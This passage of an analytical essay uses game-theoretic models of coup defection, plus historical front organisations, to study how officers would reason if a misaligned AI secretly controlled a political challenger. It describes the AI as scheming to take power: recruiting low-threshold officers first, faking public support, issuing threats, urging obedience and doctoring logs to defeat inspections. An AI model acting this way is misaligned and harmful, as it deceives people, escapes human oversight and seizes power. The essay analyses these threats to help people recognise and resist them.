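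A commander whose estimate falls exactly on the cutoff doesn't know how it compares with his colleagues' estimates. Those who think the government is weaker than he does will join. Unless he has other strong information, he thinks their share is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 per cent. If the government can survive losing 40 per cent, he sees a 60 per cent chance that more than 40 per cent will join and bring it down. That is above the 57 per cent he needs, so the cutoff must be higher than 40 per cent. The cutoff is therefore 43 per cent, where the chance of victory is exactly 57 per cent.

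So when the errors are small, a government survives if it can withstand losing more than 43 per cent of its commanders, and otherwise falls. The payoffs now decide the result instead of luck. If the penalty for a failed rebellion doubles, commanders need a 73 per cent chance of victory to rebel, and only governments that cannot withstand losing 27 per cent of them will fall.

The result depends on people relying mainly on private information. If they all hear the same precise news, such as a broadcast from a seized radio station, each person gives it weight partly because they know the others will, and both outcomes can become possible again.

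*Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models another way of influencing beliefs, in which a revolutionary vanguard uses violence to convince people that hostility to the government is more widespread than they had thought. The model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may happen and another in which it cannot. So the same society may or may not be open to revolution, even when the challenger can influence what people believe.

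### Grievance, ideology and loyalty

One objection is that officers don't only consider which side will win. They may hate the government, believe in the challenger's cause or feel bound by an oath. Kuran notes that in Iran many of the Shah's supporters switched as his defeat became likely, but some stayed loyal at great personal risk even after he had fallen. He cites these loyalists as evidence against the economist Gordon Tullock's earlier theory that people change sides as soon as they personally stand to gain more from the other side.

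The failed plot against Hitler in July 1944 offers an example of each kind of officer. Henning von Tresckow, a major general, urged his fellow conspirators to go ahead whatever the chances, because he thought it mattered that somebody had tried. Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the reserve army from Berlin, had heard enough about the plot to report it but had not. When he learned that Hitler was alive, he had the leading plotters in the building shot. The payoff example explains Fromm fairly well, but it can explain Tresckow only if it includes the value he placed on the attempt itself.

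Defenders of the models can include how an officer feels about switching sides. Suppose betraying his oath takes 7 points from the general's payoff, whoever wins. He then needs the challenger to have a 77 per cent chance of victory instead of 57. If he hates the government enough that joining its enemies is worth an extra 7 points to him, he needs only 37 per cent. An officer who gains more than 20 points from the act of joining will join whatever the challenger's chances, and one who loses more than 15 will stay even if the challenger is certain to win.

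This saves the arithmetic, but it also lets the analyst explain any choice after the event by finding a suitable amount of loyalty or hatred. Granovetter says his own model would cease to be of interest if most people had thresholds of zero or 100 per cent, because their behaviour wouldn't depend on anyone else's. It therefore matters how many officers would change their minds if they saw others move. Sudden collapses such as those in Petrograd and Tehran suggest that many often would, though an army can also collapse suddenly because its soldiers all receive the same bad news.

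People may also join a cause they think is wrong. Granovetter discusses interviews in which delinquent boys said they had not particularly wanted to steal cars, but none could admit it to the others without losing status. Officers in a wavering regiment could be in a similar position, each waiting for another to object. A convinced minority may be enough to start a defection, and those who follow may share little of its conviction.

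### What the models assume about the challenger

The models describe the people who choose in some detail, and the challenger hardly at all. They rely on three assumptions about it.

- People know who the challenger is. Kuran's opposition party has a fixed programme that it advocates in public, and the officers in Singh's account are choosing between factions of their own army. They may be badly wrong about who is winning, but they know whose side they would be joining.
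- The challenger's victory has a predictable meaning. The general can value it at +10 if he joins and −5 if he doesn't because he knows roughly what new governments do with generals. Kuran's main case already strains this assumption. Khomeini persuaded the devout that he would smash idols, the poor that he would redistribute wealth and Marxists that he would leave them free to prepare their own revolution.
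- The challenger will need its supporters after it wins. New rulers usually need officers to command troops and officials to collect taxes, which gives them a reason to reward the people who helped them. In Kuran's model, every government's power depends on how much public support it has, and this includes a government that has just taken office.

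## What changes when an AI may stand behind the challenger?

If the envoy's party is a front for an AI, the general is wrong about whose side he would be joining, but he may still make the same choice. He sees a human leader, weighs the leader's odds and promises as he would any other challenger's, and joins once the odds pass 57 per cent. The models of elite defection therefore predict his choice as well as they would in an ordinary coup, though they don't predict its consequences.

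Suppose the officer joins when the party has a 60 per cent chance of winning, expecting to do slightly better than by staying loyal. If a misaligned AI controls the party, and its victory would leave everyone at −100, joining is actually worth −68 and staying −60. He has risked execution for a government post he will never get, although he would have faced most of that expected loss even if he had stayed loyal. A political scientist with good data on officers' beliefs could predict the defections correctly without learning who had taken power.

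The AI may still change what goes into the officers' reasoning. It can improve the party's odds by planning well, and it can work out which officers have low thresholds and approach them first.

### Adding suspicion to the payoffs

A general who suspects that a misaligned AI controls the party assigns this some probability q. If a human controls the party, the general's payoffs are the same as before. If the AI controls it and the party wins, everyone gets −100, whether or not they joined. Like the earlier figures, −100 is illustrative.

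The challenger's victory is then worth 10(1 − q) − 100q to someone who joined and −5(1 − q) − 100q to someone who stayed. The difference between them is 15(1 − q), so he does better by joining when

15(1 − q)p > 20(1 − p),

which simplifies to p > 20/(35 − 15q). His threshold is 57 per cent if he has no suspicion, 73 per cent if he thinks an AI is as likely as not, and 100 per cent if he is sure of it.

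The 100-point loss from an AI victory drops out of the formula because someone who cannot affect who wins will suffer it on either side. He weighs only the difference between joining and staying, so his threshold would be the same if the loss were a million points. The threshold still rises as he grows more suspicious that an AI is behind the challenger, because he expects neither a ministry from an AI nor any special punishment for having opposed it.

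So the result depends on how differently the AI would treat the people who joined and the people who didn't.

| If the AI wins | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses 100 | 57% | 73% | 100% |
| Joiners lose 50, others lose 100 | 57% | 38% | 29% |
| Joiners lose 90, others lose 105 | 57% | 57% | 57% |

In the second row, suspicion makes people more willing to join. Someone who is certain that an AI controls the front needs only half the chance of victory that he would need to join a human leader. He joins out of fear, since he still loses 50 points if the front wins and would much rather it had never existed. Suspicion strengthens bandwagoning whenever an AI victory would leave joiners better off than others by more than the 15 points that separate them after a human victory. An AI could create that gap by sparing its supporters or by threatening everyone else, provided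 people believed it.

In the last row, the AI does its harm but also honours the leader's promises and threats, so suspicion does not change the threshold.

Suspicion of an AI may also rise along with the party's apparent chance of winning, because a party that performs astonishingly well looks both more likely to win and more likely to have something unusual behind it. Suppose the general gives the party a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of having an AI behind it, which is only just enough for him to join. A run of successes then raises the two figures to 80 and 60 per cent. Even if the AI's victory would harm everyone equally, the chance of winning he needs to see before joining has risen only to 77 per cent, so he still joins, though he now believes he is probably helping an AI.

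The envoy asked only that the troops stay in barracks. Suppose the payoffs for standing aside are the same as before, the loss is equal for everyone, and there is an even chance that an AI is behind the challenger. The general would then stand aside if the challenger had at least a 53 per cent chance of winning, up from 36 per cent with no AI. He would prefer to join outright only if that chance reached 80 per cent. A front that arouses suspicion could therefore still get his neutrality with little better than even odds of winning.

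### Officers whose choice matters

The loss from an AI victory cancels out of the choice between joining and staying only for people who cannot influence the result. Two hypothetical officers each give the party a 75 per cent chance of winning and a 50 per cent chance of being controlled by an AI, and both expect an AI victory to leave everyone 100 points worse off. The first is a staff officer whose choice does not affect the result. He joins because joining is worth 0.625 points more to him than staying.

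The second commands troops near the capital, and his joining would raise the party's chance of victory from 75 to 85 per cent. If he joins, victory is worth −45 to him on average, compared with −20 for a failed rebellion. The ten-point rise in the chance of victory therefore lowers the expected value of joining by 2.5 points, leaving it 1.875 points below that of staying. With a human challenger, the same influence would have been a reason to join. On these figures, his influence becomes a reason not to join once his suspicion that an AI is behind the challenger passes about 27 per cent.

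The general in the opening example had even more influence, since he could raise the party's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. He would join only if he put the chance that an AI controlled it below about 12 per cent. Once he had joined, a colleague with no influence would follow if he put that chance below 43 per cent. This is mildly encouraging, because the people whose caution matters most also have the most reason to be cautious. The protection is much weaker if the AI would spare its supporters. Suppose joiners lose 50 and others lose 100 if the AI wins. An officer who is certain that an AI controls the party, and can raise its chance of winning by ten points, then joins if that chance is already at least 33 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for someone without influence.

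A front could also recruit several minor officers instead of one important one. If five captains each raise the party's chance by two percentage points, together they raise it from 75 to 85 per cent. Each captain gains by joining, whatever the other four do. But if all five join, each is 1.875 points worse off than if they had all stayed loyal. Convincing officers that victory is inevitable has a similar effect, because each then believes his own choice no longer matters.

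Officers who care about other people may think differently. *Collective Procrastination and Protest Cycles* (Gieczewski and Kocak, 2023) models citizens who are partly altruistic and may therefore protest to change the outcome even when protesting brings them no private benefit. Concern for others similarly increases the loss an officer would feel if the AI won. If he counts its victory as a loss of 10,000 points because he is thinking of his whole country, he stays loyal even if his influence is little more than a hundredth of a percentage point. But he has to believe that the alternative is better, just as willingness to protest in the model also depends on what people expect from the status quo. An officer who thought that some other AI would soon take power under the present government would see little point in keeping this one out.

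### Relying on a colleague's doubts

So far q has been a fixed opinion, but officers can also learn from what others do. *Collective Action with Uncertain Payoffs* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2011) analyses revolts in which nobody knows for certain how good or bad success would be. Each citizen has only private information about this, and must use it to estimate both the benefit of a successful revolt and what other citizens will probably do.

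*Incomplete information games of conflict and collective action*, a doctoral thesis (Shadmehr, 2011), models two people deciding whether to revolt. They overthrow the government only if both revolt, and anyone who revolts alone faces punishment. If the first person revolts, the second one's choice decides the outcome, and that choice reflects information the first doesn't have. Revolting is safer than it looks because the second person can stop a revolution he has reason to think is bad. When neither person fears a failed revolt too much, each revolts on weaker evidence than he would accept if he relied only on his own information.

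Two colonels could reason this way about a front that needs both their brigades. Each has heard a worrying rumour about the party's AI, but agrees to join because he believes the other would refuse if he knew anything worse. This works only if the other really would refuse. Shadmehr and Bernhardt find that a citizen who is too willing to revolt makes others less willing, which makes sense because they can no longer rely on him to block a bad revolution. The danger with a front is that each colonel assumes the other is being careful when he is in fact eager to join.

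Some of their other results would favour a front. Less accurate information about the value of a revolution can make revolt more likely, while public signals from other citizens can make it less likely. Shadmehr's thesis also finds that better communication reduces the incentive to revolt when punishment is fairly mild and people's private knowledge is accurate. An AI might therefore do better if it kept the colonels from communicating with each other. Heavier penalties might not help, because Shadmehr finds that increasing punishment may force the state to punish more people until the punishment is harsh enough.

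These results fit a coup only loosely. Officers who join a failed coup may face execution rather than a mild penalty. In the two-person game, each player can also block the revolution by refusing to join. No single captain in an army of 100,000 can do that, so each has less reason to join on weak evidence in the hope that somebody else will correct his mistake.

A leader, too, can benefit from followers who might refuse. *Vanguards in Revolution* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2014) models a revolt in which a leader moves first, a follower then decides whether to join, and the revolt succeeds only if both take part. An obedient follower reduces the leader's risk of revolting alone. But he also joins when his own information suggests that success would be worse than the status quo, so the leader loses a safeguard against disasters such as the one that befell the Jacobins in the French Revolution.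 The leader therefore limits her use of coercion even when she can punish a disobedient follower as much as she likes.

A human leader who unknowingly fronted for an AI would have the same reason to value a sceptical general. The AI would not, because it wants a victory that the general would stop if he understood it. It might advise the leader to promote obedient officers and threaten the rest. A confident leader could find that advice attractive anyway, because in the model a leader wants harsher coercion when she trusts her own information more than her follower trusts it.

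### When everyone assumes someone else checked

Officers who join one after another can mislead each other even if they all reason sensibly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes the mechanism, an informational cascade, which begins when a person's best choice, after seeing what others did, is to copy them regardless of his own information.

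In their simplest model, people in a queue choose whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each gets a private hint that is right more often than not, and sees the choices of the people ahead but not their hints. The following steps apply the model to officers and a front.

1. The first officer follows his hint.
2. The second can infer what the first one's hint was. If his own agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin.
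3. If the first two have both joined, the third joins even if his own hint is bad, because their choices outweigh it.
4. The fourth learns nothing from the third's choice. He is in the same position, so he joins too, as does everybody after him.

If each hint is right 70 per cent of the time, their formulas give a 0.04 per cent chance that no cascade has started after ten officers. When the party really is a front, the officers end up joining it in about a quarter of such queues. A hundred officers who pooled their hints and went with the majority would almost never make that mistake. In a cascade, though, the army acts on the hints of only the first few officers in the queue.

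A front could produce a worse result, because the first recruits may have no hints about who controls the party's AI. One might join for a promotion and another out of hatred for the defence minister, without either asking about the AI. Later recruits may still take this early support as a sign that the first ones looked into it.

A major might start with q at 50 per cent. He believes that a careful colleague would always join a party that humans controlled, but would discover an AI 80 per cent of the time and then refuse. When one such colleague joins, the major's suspicion falls to 17 per cent and his threshold falls from 73 to 62 per cent, assuming that an AI's victory would harm everyone equally. If three colleagues join and he thinks each inquired separately, his suspicion falls below 1 per cent and he decides almost as if an AI were impossible. But if none of the three had checked,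 his suspicion should have stayed at 50 per cent.

The order of recruitment also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else follows at once. They suggest that someone who wants a village to adopt a better sanitary method should first win over its best-informed leaders. A front would have the same reason to start with the head of the army's cyber command, since other officers would assume that he would have noticed an AI behind it. People who choose later can be better off if the first person is slightly less well informed than they are, because the second person then uses his own judgment, which gives those after him more information.

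Cascades are also fragile, because even a public signal weaker than one person's private hint can make people use their own information again. In a numerical example where private hints are right 75 per cent of the time, the thousandth person has an 81 per cent chance of being in a correct cascade without any public information, and a 98 per cent chance if about ten public signals arrive along the way.

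That fragility helps only if the information comes in time. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a New Mexico village where 60 per cent of 84 growers had taken up a hybrid corn by 1947, but only 3 per cent still used it two years later because the villagers decided it tasted worse. The growers could go back to the old corn, but officers might discover what controlled the party only after it had taken the ministries, when leaving would be much harder. The basic model also gives people no reward for being on the larger side. A coup does reward them for this, so an officer who stops believing that his colleagues checked may still join because so many of them have joined.

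### Faking the support

A front that gains from visible support has a reason to fake it. In the earlier example of ten commanders, the first mutinied alone if the second needed to see two defections before joining. A single false report of another defection would bring in the second and third commanders, and eventually all ten. By then the real defections would be enough to keep everyone in without the false report. Plotters have long bluffed this way, but AI could make bluffing easier and produce far more fake signs of support.

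*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a common aim, vary what they write and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. Such a swarm could make a view appear to have majority support by promoting it in communities that otherwise disagree. The paper presents these harms as conditional. It also cites a human-run Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

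There is still little evidence of working swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes their full capabilities as emerging rather than entrenched. It predicts that the nearest threat will combine AI's scale with human cultural knowledge, credibility and strategic judgment, which is roughly how an AI and its human front would divide the work. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) developed a way of detecting AI-written campaigns and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in data from the 2024 US presidential election, though this does not establish whether anyone changed their mind.

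Two cases involve officials, who are closer to the general's position than ordinary social media users are. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air quality agency rejected rules to phase out gas appliances after more than 20,000 opposing comments arrived through CiviClick, which sells AI-powered advocacy software. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* quotes an agency spokesperson who called the number unusually high. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) reports that the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and most of those who replied denied having sent anything.

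The vote was 7–5, so two members could have reversed it. Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that the consultant who ran the campaign said CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", and that agency sources agreed the emails had influenced the board. But the consultant said this in a sponsored interview and had an interest in claiming credit. The gas industry was also fighting the agency in court, which gave board members another reason to hesitate. Wilkins adds that it isn't clear where in the campaign anyone used AI.

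A larger effort failed in Britain. Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026) describes research on a 2023 government consultation in which officials classified 90,835 of 118,756 responses as fraudulent. Nearly all the fraudulent responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Support for the restrictions was 79.6 per cent among valid responses, but would have been about 19 per cent if officials had counted every response. The researchers could not establish who was responsible.

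The fake British responses were crude. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*, they came in rapid succession from a small cluster of internet addresses, repeated the same wording, and in all but two cases chose the same multiple-choice answer. An ordinary script could have done that, although headlines attributed the responses to AI. A more capable system would vary its wording and timing, and officials might find its responses harder to tell from real ones.

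Neither case involved a coup, and officers have better ways to check whether support is real than a regulator reading emails from strangers. The general has known many of the other commanders for years and can telephone them. If he knows how easy it is to fake public enthusiasm, he should give it less weight, even when it is real. Faked support would probably work best on him during the few hours of the coup, when he has to decide before his colleagues return his calls.

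## Can a front keep its promises to those who join?

The general's calculation so far is based on the assumption that he gets the ministry, and his 10 points, if a human leads the party and it wins. But the leader makes that offer when he needs the general's brigade, and would have to honour it once he had the palace, the police and many other candidates for the post. When the envoy calls, the general already knows that the leader will later have both the power and a reason to break the promise, which social scientists call a commitment problem.

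### Why rulers usually pay

A general who helps overthrow a government has no legal way to make the next one give him his promised reward. New rulers keep such promises mainly because they still need supporters, and two lines of research in political science describe how strong that incentive is.

Selectorate theory comes from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the members whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. A ruler keeps the coalition loyal with benefits that outsiders don't get. Sitting rulers can promise these benefits more credibly than challengers can, because they have already settled on the people they want to keep. A challenger takes whatever help he can find and may prefer other people once he is secure. If 500 officers are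 eligible and the new ruler needs 50, a helper he likes no better than the rest has a one in ten chance of keeping a place in the coalition.

Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) examines what allies can do when a dictator begins to cheat them. Their main remedy is to remove him. Insiders ousted about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means in the decades after the Second World War. The threat of removal works badly when allies can't see the ruler gathering power or don't trust one another to act. A ruler who hides his moves well enough can go from sharing power to holding all of it. Committees that meet regularly make this harder because members notice sooner that something is wrong.

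### A promise that two parties have to keep

Let k be the chance that the general gets his ministry if the party wins. If the leader breaks the promise, the general is retired like the officers who stayed loyal and ends up at −5. Victory is then worth 10k − 5(1 − k) to him if he joined and −5 if he didn't, a difference of 15k. He does better by joining when

15kp > 20(1 − p),

so his threshold is 20/(20 + 15k). At even odds that the leader keeps his word, he needs the party to have a 73 per cent chance of winning.

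A new ruler may also do worse than retire him. Someone who has betrayed one government could betray another, and he knows how the coup was organised. The last column assumes that a broken promise means prison, which is scored at −20.

| Chance that the promise is kept | Threshold if a broken promise means retirement | Threshold if it means prison |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57% | 57% |
| 75% | 64% | 73% |
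| 50% | 73% | 100% |
| 25% | 84% | He never gains by joining |

A front keeps a promise only if its leader wants to and the AI behind him allows it. If the leader would keep three promises in four, and the AI would allow two-thirds of those, then k, the chance that a promise is kept, is 50 per cent. A general who judges the leader perfectly but overlooks the AI would take k to be 75 per cent, and so set his threshold at 64 per cent when it should be 73.

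He reached the same 73 per cent figure when he saw an even chance that an AI controlled the party and would harm everyone equally. The two formulas match whenever k equals 1 − q. An officer who cannot affect the result can therefore treat a suspected AI backer as officers have always treated a ruler with a reputation for breaking his word.

For a pivotal officer, the risk of a broken promise is quite different from the risk that an AI is behind the party. The commander who could raise the party's chance from 75 to 85 per cent stayed loyal when there was an even chance of an AI behind it. If the only risk is an even chance of a broken promise, he joins, and is on average 2.875 points better off for it. A dishonest ruler would deny him the ministry, but he would lose 100 points if an AI won, and he would have helped it win.

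A front also weakens the remedy that Svolik describes. Suppose the party's generals discover that the leader is cheating them and depose him. If the AI was the one withholding their rewards, it remains in place to advise his successor, and it might even have encouraged the plot.

### When the winner no longer needs helpers

All this assumes that the winner will need officers and officials, but AI may eventually be able to replace them. Forethought warns that a coup leader could then replace even his closest allies, and that strikes and civil disobedience could lose much of their force.

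In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that people who seized power in the past had to offer their supporters an ideology and a plausible excuse, and to avoid orders that the supporters would refuse. He mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because too many parts of society would no longer cooperate. He thinks that with capable enough AI, the government might have replaced them.

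In selectorate theory, automation shrinks the winning coalition. If the new ruler needed only 5 of the 500 officers instead of 50, and chose them without regard to past favours, a helper's chance of lasting would fall from one in ten to one in a hundred. The threshold would rise from 93 to 99 per cent. This calculation overstates the change, since even a ruthless ruler might prefer officers he knows, and under the theory a challenger would reward his first supporters for a while before reshuffling them. But it still implies that a challenger known to be close to automating the army should find officers harder to recruit.

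A plotter could do without the general after automating much less than the whole army. Davidson tells AXRP that a plotter might need only 10 per cent of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to him, as long as the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Robots outnumbering soldiers may therefore be the wrong warning sign for an officer to watch for.

The leader of a front is in a similar position to the people he recruits. According to Forethought, a coup that relies on a deceptively misaligned AI might well succeed for a time, until the AI takes power itself. The leader would then lose his office and be unable to reward his recruits, even if the general was right to think he had made his promises in good faith.

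Even if nobody trusts a front's promises, it can still recruit through threats. Suppose the general is certain that he will never get his ministry, so k is zero. He also believes that a victorious party would imprison loyal officers, an outcome he values at −20, but only retire those who had helped it. His threshold is again 57 per cent, the same as when he fully trusted the promise. Threats have a commitment problem too, because punishing people after a victory takes effort and may bring no benefit. The problem is smaller during the fighting, when the party has an immediate reason to shoot officers who resist.

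### Who can make a believable deal?

Some of the same people have argued about whether an AI's promises could be trusted. In July 2025, Kokotajlo reposted on LessWrong, as *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, an essay in which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued that people might be able to defend themselves against the attacks in that scenario. In the comments, Finnveden replied that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Another commenter, GideonF, doubted this and suggested that one of the AIs might do better by helping humanity defeat the others in return for, say, 80 per cent of all future resources.

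Thane Ruthenis argued that people cannot make a real deal with a superintelligence, because they can neither enforce it nor check that it is valid. In Ruthenis's view, the AI would betray them "once we're no longer useful" and would sabotage any tool it gave them to verify its compliance, even one that came with a mathematical proof.

Davidson thought that people were better placed to make deals than a misaligned AI, because they can make promises through legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. A misaligned AI can't use those institutions, and its fellow conspirators know that it plans to break the law and lie to gain power, so its promises to other AIs are less credible. He compared this with revolutions whose leaders undermine the rule of law and then turn on one another, and with countries that suffer repeated coups. He also allowed that a superintelligent AI might have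 some way to bind itself to its promises that people lacked or wouldn't use.

Finnveden replied that the AIs wouldn't need to trust promises, because they would try to make sure each kept some bargaining power after the takeover. Davidson accepted this, but pointed out that people could do the same and also rely on the law.

In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Davidson and Finnveden discuss promises between AIs and promises that people make to AIs. Only Ruthenis deals directly with what an AI promises people. Davidson's argument seems to apply here too, because an officer who joins a coup helps destroy the courts that might have protected him. It applies less well to a front that stays within the law. A company can put a manager's shares in his name, and a party that wins an election inherits working courts and a pension system. Such promises hold as long as the AI leaves those institutions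 alone, which may be years.

Finnveden's reply suggests that an officer should ask to keep command of his own brigade, which gives him some bargaining power. A post that the leader can take away gives him none. He also gains some if he leaves evidence of the AI's role with a lawyer abroad, who will publish it if anything happens to him. But commanding the brigade gives him less power as the army automates, and the evidence stops protecting him once exposure can no longer hurt the AI.

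He could also insist on payment in advance. If the front gives his family money worth 10 points that they keep whoever wins, and he expects nothing afterwards, he gains by joining at a 50 per cent chance of victory. He would need a higher chance to join in return for a ministry, even if he fully trusted the leader to deliver it. But paying in advance shifts the risk to the front, because the general can take the money and stay in barracks.

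### Would it cost an AI much to pay?

The case for expecting payment is that it would be cheap. Davidson noted in the thread that people wouldn't have to offer an AI a large share of all resources if each additional unit was worth less to it than the last. The same reasoning applies to an AI paying people. An AI that had taken over a large economy could pay 10,000 helpers a million dollars a year each with about a ten-thousandth of the world's current annual output.

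However, the AI needs a reason to reward its helpers, even if doing so would take very little. If they can no longer affect anything it cares about, it gains slightly by cheating them and loses nothing. It would need some other motive to keep its promise, even a weak one. For example, it might place a slight value on keeping its word, or think that other AIs would deal with it more readily if it did.

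The AI might also keep its promises to attract more recruits. An AI that had taken one country and was trying to take a second would have good reason to treat the first country's officers well and let officers in the second see it. This is probably the best reason to expect an AI to keep its promises, but it has two limits. It no longer applies once the AI needs no more recruits, so people who join late have less reason to expect to be rewarded than those who join early. And the AI can earn a reputation for keeping promises only if people know it is behind the front. Otherwise, officers whom the front cheats will blame its leader, and the AI can start again behind someone else.

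The kind of reward also matters. The general wants a ministry, which would give him control over troops or money, and an AI that expected any resistance would give up far more by granting that than by granting a villa. Suppose the AI instead offers him a comfortable retirement, worth 3 points to the ministry's 10, and he is sure of getting it. His threshold is then 71 per cent, slightly lower than for an even chance of the ministry. A front that made a modest promise believable would therefore do about as well as one whose grand promise was half believed. The host governments in AI Futures Project's scenario had bargained for military parity, which their AI had no reason to preserve after it got a better offer.

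### Two men in a Romanian government

Gheorghe Tătărescu had twice been prime minister of Romania before the war, and in the 1920s he had helped outlaw the Communist Party. In March 1945 he became deputy prime minister and foreign minister in a Communist-controlled government. He led a breakaway wing of the National Liberal Party, but the party's main leaders refused to join the government.

Tătărescu took part knowing that the Communists were gaining influence and that the Soviet Union stood behind them. The Soviet army occupied Romania, and Country Studies, a US Library of Congress handbook series, describes how the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, rushed to Bucharest in late February to engineer the change of government. Tătărescu had been talking to Soviet officials for some time. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation of the Allied Control Commission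 Official in Romania* (1945) covers a 12 January meeting at which he described the factions in his own party and its relations with others. He told the official that Ion Mihalache, a leader of the rival National Peasants' Party, was very jealous of the Communists' growing influence.

The new cabinet called itself a government of broad democratic concentration. Hi-story Lessons' *Formarea guvernului Petru Groza şi începutul comunizării României* (2018) describes the appointments of Tătărescu and the prime minister, Petru Groza, as cosmetic and meant for the Western allies. The cabinet was a front in the usual sense, except that almost everyone in Bucharest knew about its backer.

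As an immediate reward, Tătărescu's faction received four ministries besides his own, including finance and industry. The Communists took interior, justice and defence, the ministries with the power to enforce or break a bargain.

Tătărescu's longer-term expectations are harder to establish. In December 1945, the Gisborne Herald's *Rumania's Policy* (1945) reported that he favoured permanent collaboration with Russia but also wanted to restore diplomatic relations with Britain and America, and that his party opposed all confiscation and nationalisation. He may have believed that private property would survive under Soviet protection, or he may have needed to tell his followers so. His conduct in office gave Moscow little cause for complaint. Melbourne (1945), the American representative in Bucharest, reported in *The Acting Representative in Rumania (Melbourne) to the Acting Secretary of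 State* that Tătărescu's faction was conceding more to the Soviets in economic talks than the known pressure seemed to justify, and doing so unusually quickly.

Tătărescu's usefulness to the Communists declined as the West accepted the government. Britain and the United States recognised it in February 1946, and Romania signed its peace treaty a year later. On 22 May 1947 he sent the coalition's leaders a critical memorandum. In *Revolta „tovarășului de drum”. Memoriul lui Gheorghe Tătărescu din 22 mai 1947*, Onisoru calls the result an unexpected crisis. The Communist press attacked him, and that autumn prosecutors alleged that employees of his ministry had conspired against the state. Șandru writes in *Gheorghe Tătărescu* that the Communists sacked him on 6 November, but in other accounts he resigned. The government nationalised industry in June 1948. In 1950 it imprisoned him and three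 of his brothers at Sighet, and it held him until 1955.

The sequence fits the commitment problem well, since he lost his post within nine months of the treaty that made him dispensable. But relations between Moscow and the West were also collapsing that year, and he had just rebelled, so the Communists might have kept someone more compliant.

The Communists did keep Groza. He was a rich landowner who led a peasant organisation, the Ploughmen's Front, and he never joined the Communist Party. He remained prime minister until 1952 and then served as formal head of state until he died in 1958. The Ploughmen's Front had been under Communist control since about 1944, so he had little independent support to bargain with and posed little threat to his partners. In 1953 he accepted its dissolution. His reward was to keep his titles, which were easy for the Communists to grant and gave him very little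 power over them.

Tătărescu's choice looks better beside the fate of those who refused. A court sentenced Iuliu Maniu, who led the National Peasants' Party, to life imprisonment in 1947, and he died at Sighet. Dinu Brătianu, the Liberal leader who had expelled Tătărescu, also died there. Tătărescu held office for two and a half years and survived prison. Although the backer broke whatever understanding Tătărescu thought he had, he may still have done better than if he had stayed loyal.

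The Soviets did keep one promise. According to Hi-story Lessons, before the king gave way in March 1945 they had offered to return Northern Transylvania to Romania, which had lost it to Hungary in 1940. They agreed to the transfer within days of Groza's appointment. The land came from Hungary, so they gave up nothing themselves, and the transfer made a weak government more popular while they still needed it to be.

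## Would those who join know what stands behind the front?

Anyone who joined Groza's cabinet in 1945 knew that the Soviet Union stood behind it. The general in the opening example doesn't know whether the party has a hidden backer, and finding out could raise the chance of victory he needs before joining from 57 per cent to 100. Many others who faced the same question answered it wrongly.

Nobody has documented an AI running a political front. The closest evidence comes from secret services, which have set up organisations whose members did not know whom they were serving. Three cases are unusually well documented.

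| | Operation Trust | Crypto AG | Anom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it seemed to be** | A monarchist underground in Soviet Russia | A neutral Swiss maker of cipher machines | A phone company for criminals |
| **Hidden backer** | The Soviet secret police | The CIA and West German intelligence | The FBI |
| **Who knew** | Its controllers and some of its leaders | A few managers and several friendly secret services | The FBI, partner police forces and an informant |
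| **How long the secret lasted** | About six years | Fifty years, despite public suspicion | Under three years |
| **What ended it** | A defector | A leaked CIA history | The FBI's own announcement |

### Inspecting a false underground

The Soviet secret police began Operation Trust in 1921, after arresting Alexander Yakushev, a former tsarist official who had been talking to monarchists abroad. He agreed to head a Monarchist Union of Central Russia, which used a sham credit association as its cover and presented itself to Russian exiles as a resistance movement. The police used it to identify their real opponents. Some who joined were sincere monarchists who didn't know, as Yakushev did, that the police were behind it.

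The exiles did try to check. Vasily Shulgin, a politician who had helped receive the Tsar's abdication, secretly crossed the border in the winter of 1925–26 to see the country for himself. He came back convinced and wrote a book about his journey. But his guides belonged to the operation, and its controllers read the manuscript before he published it.

A parallel operation caught Boris Savinkov, who had more reason than most to be careful. As a young revolutionary he had been deputy to a terrorist leader who turned out to be a police agent. Savinkov sent a trusted lieutenant, Sergei Pavlovsky, into Russia to inspect the supposed underground. The police arrested Pavlovsky and made him write reassuring letters. When Savinkov followed in August 1924, they arrested him too.

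Both men relied on channels that the backer controlled. The general could make the same mistake by asking the party's technical director to inspect the AI's logs. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI controls the party, and that an honest inspection would catch such an AI half the time. One clean report lowers his suspicion to 33 per cent, and three independent ones lower it to 11 per cent. But if the AI could doctor the logs behind all three, his suspicion should stay at 50 per cent.

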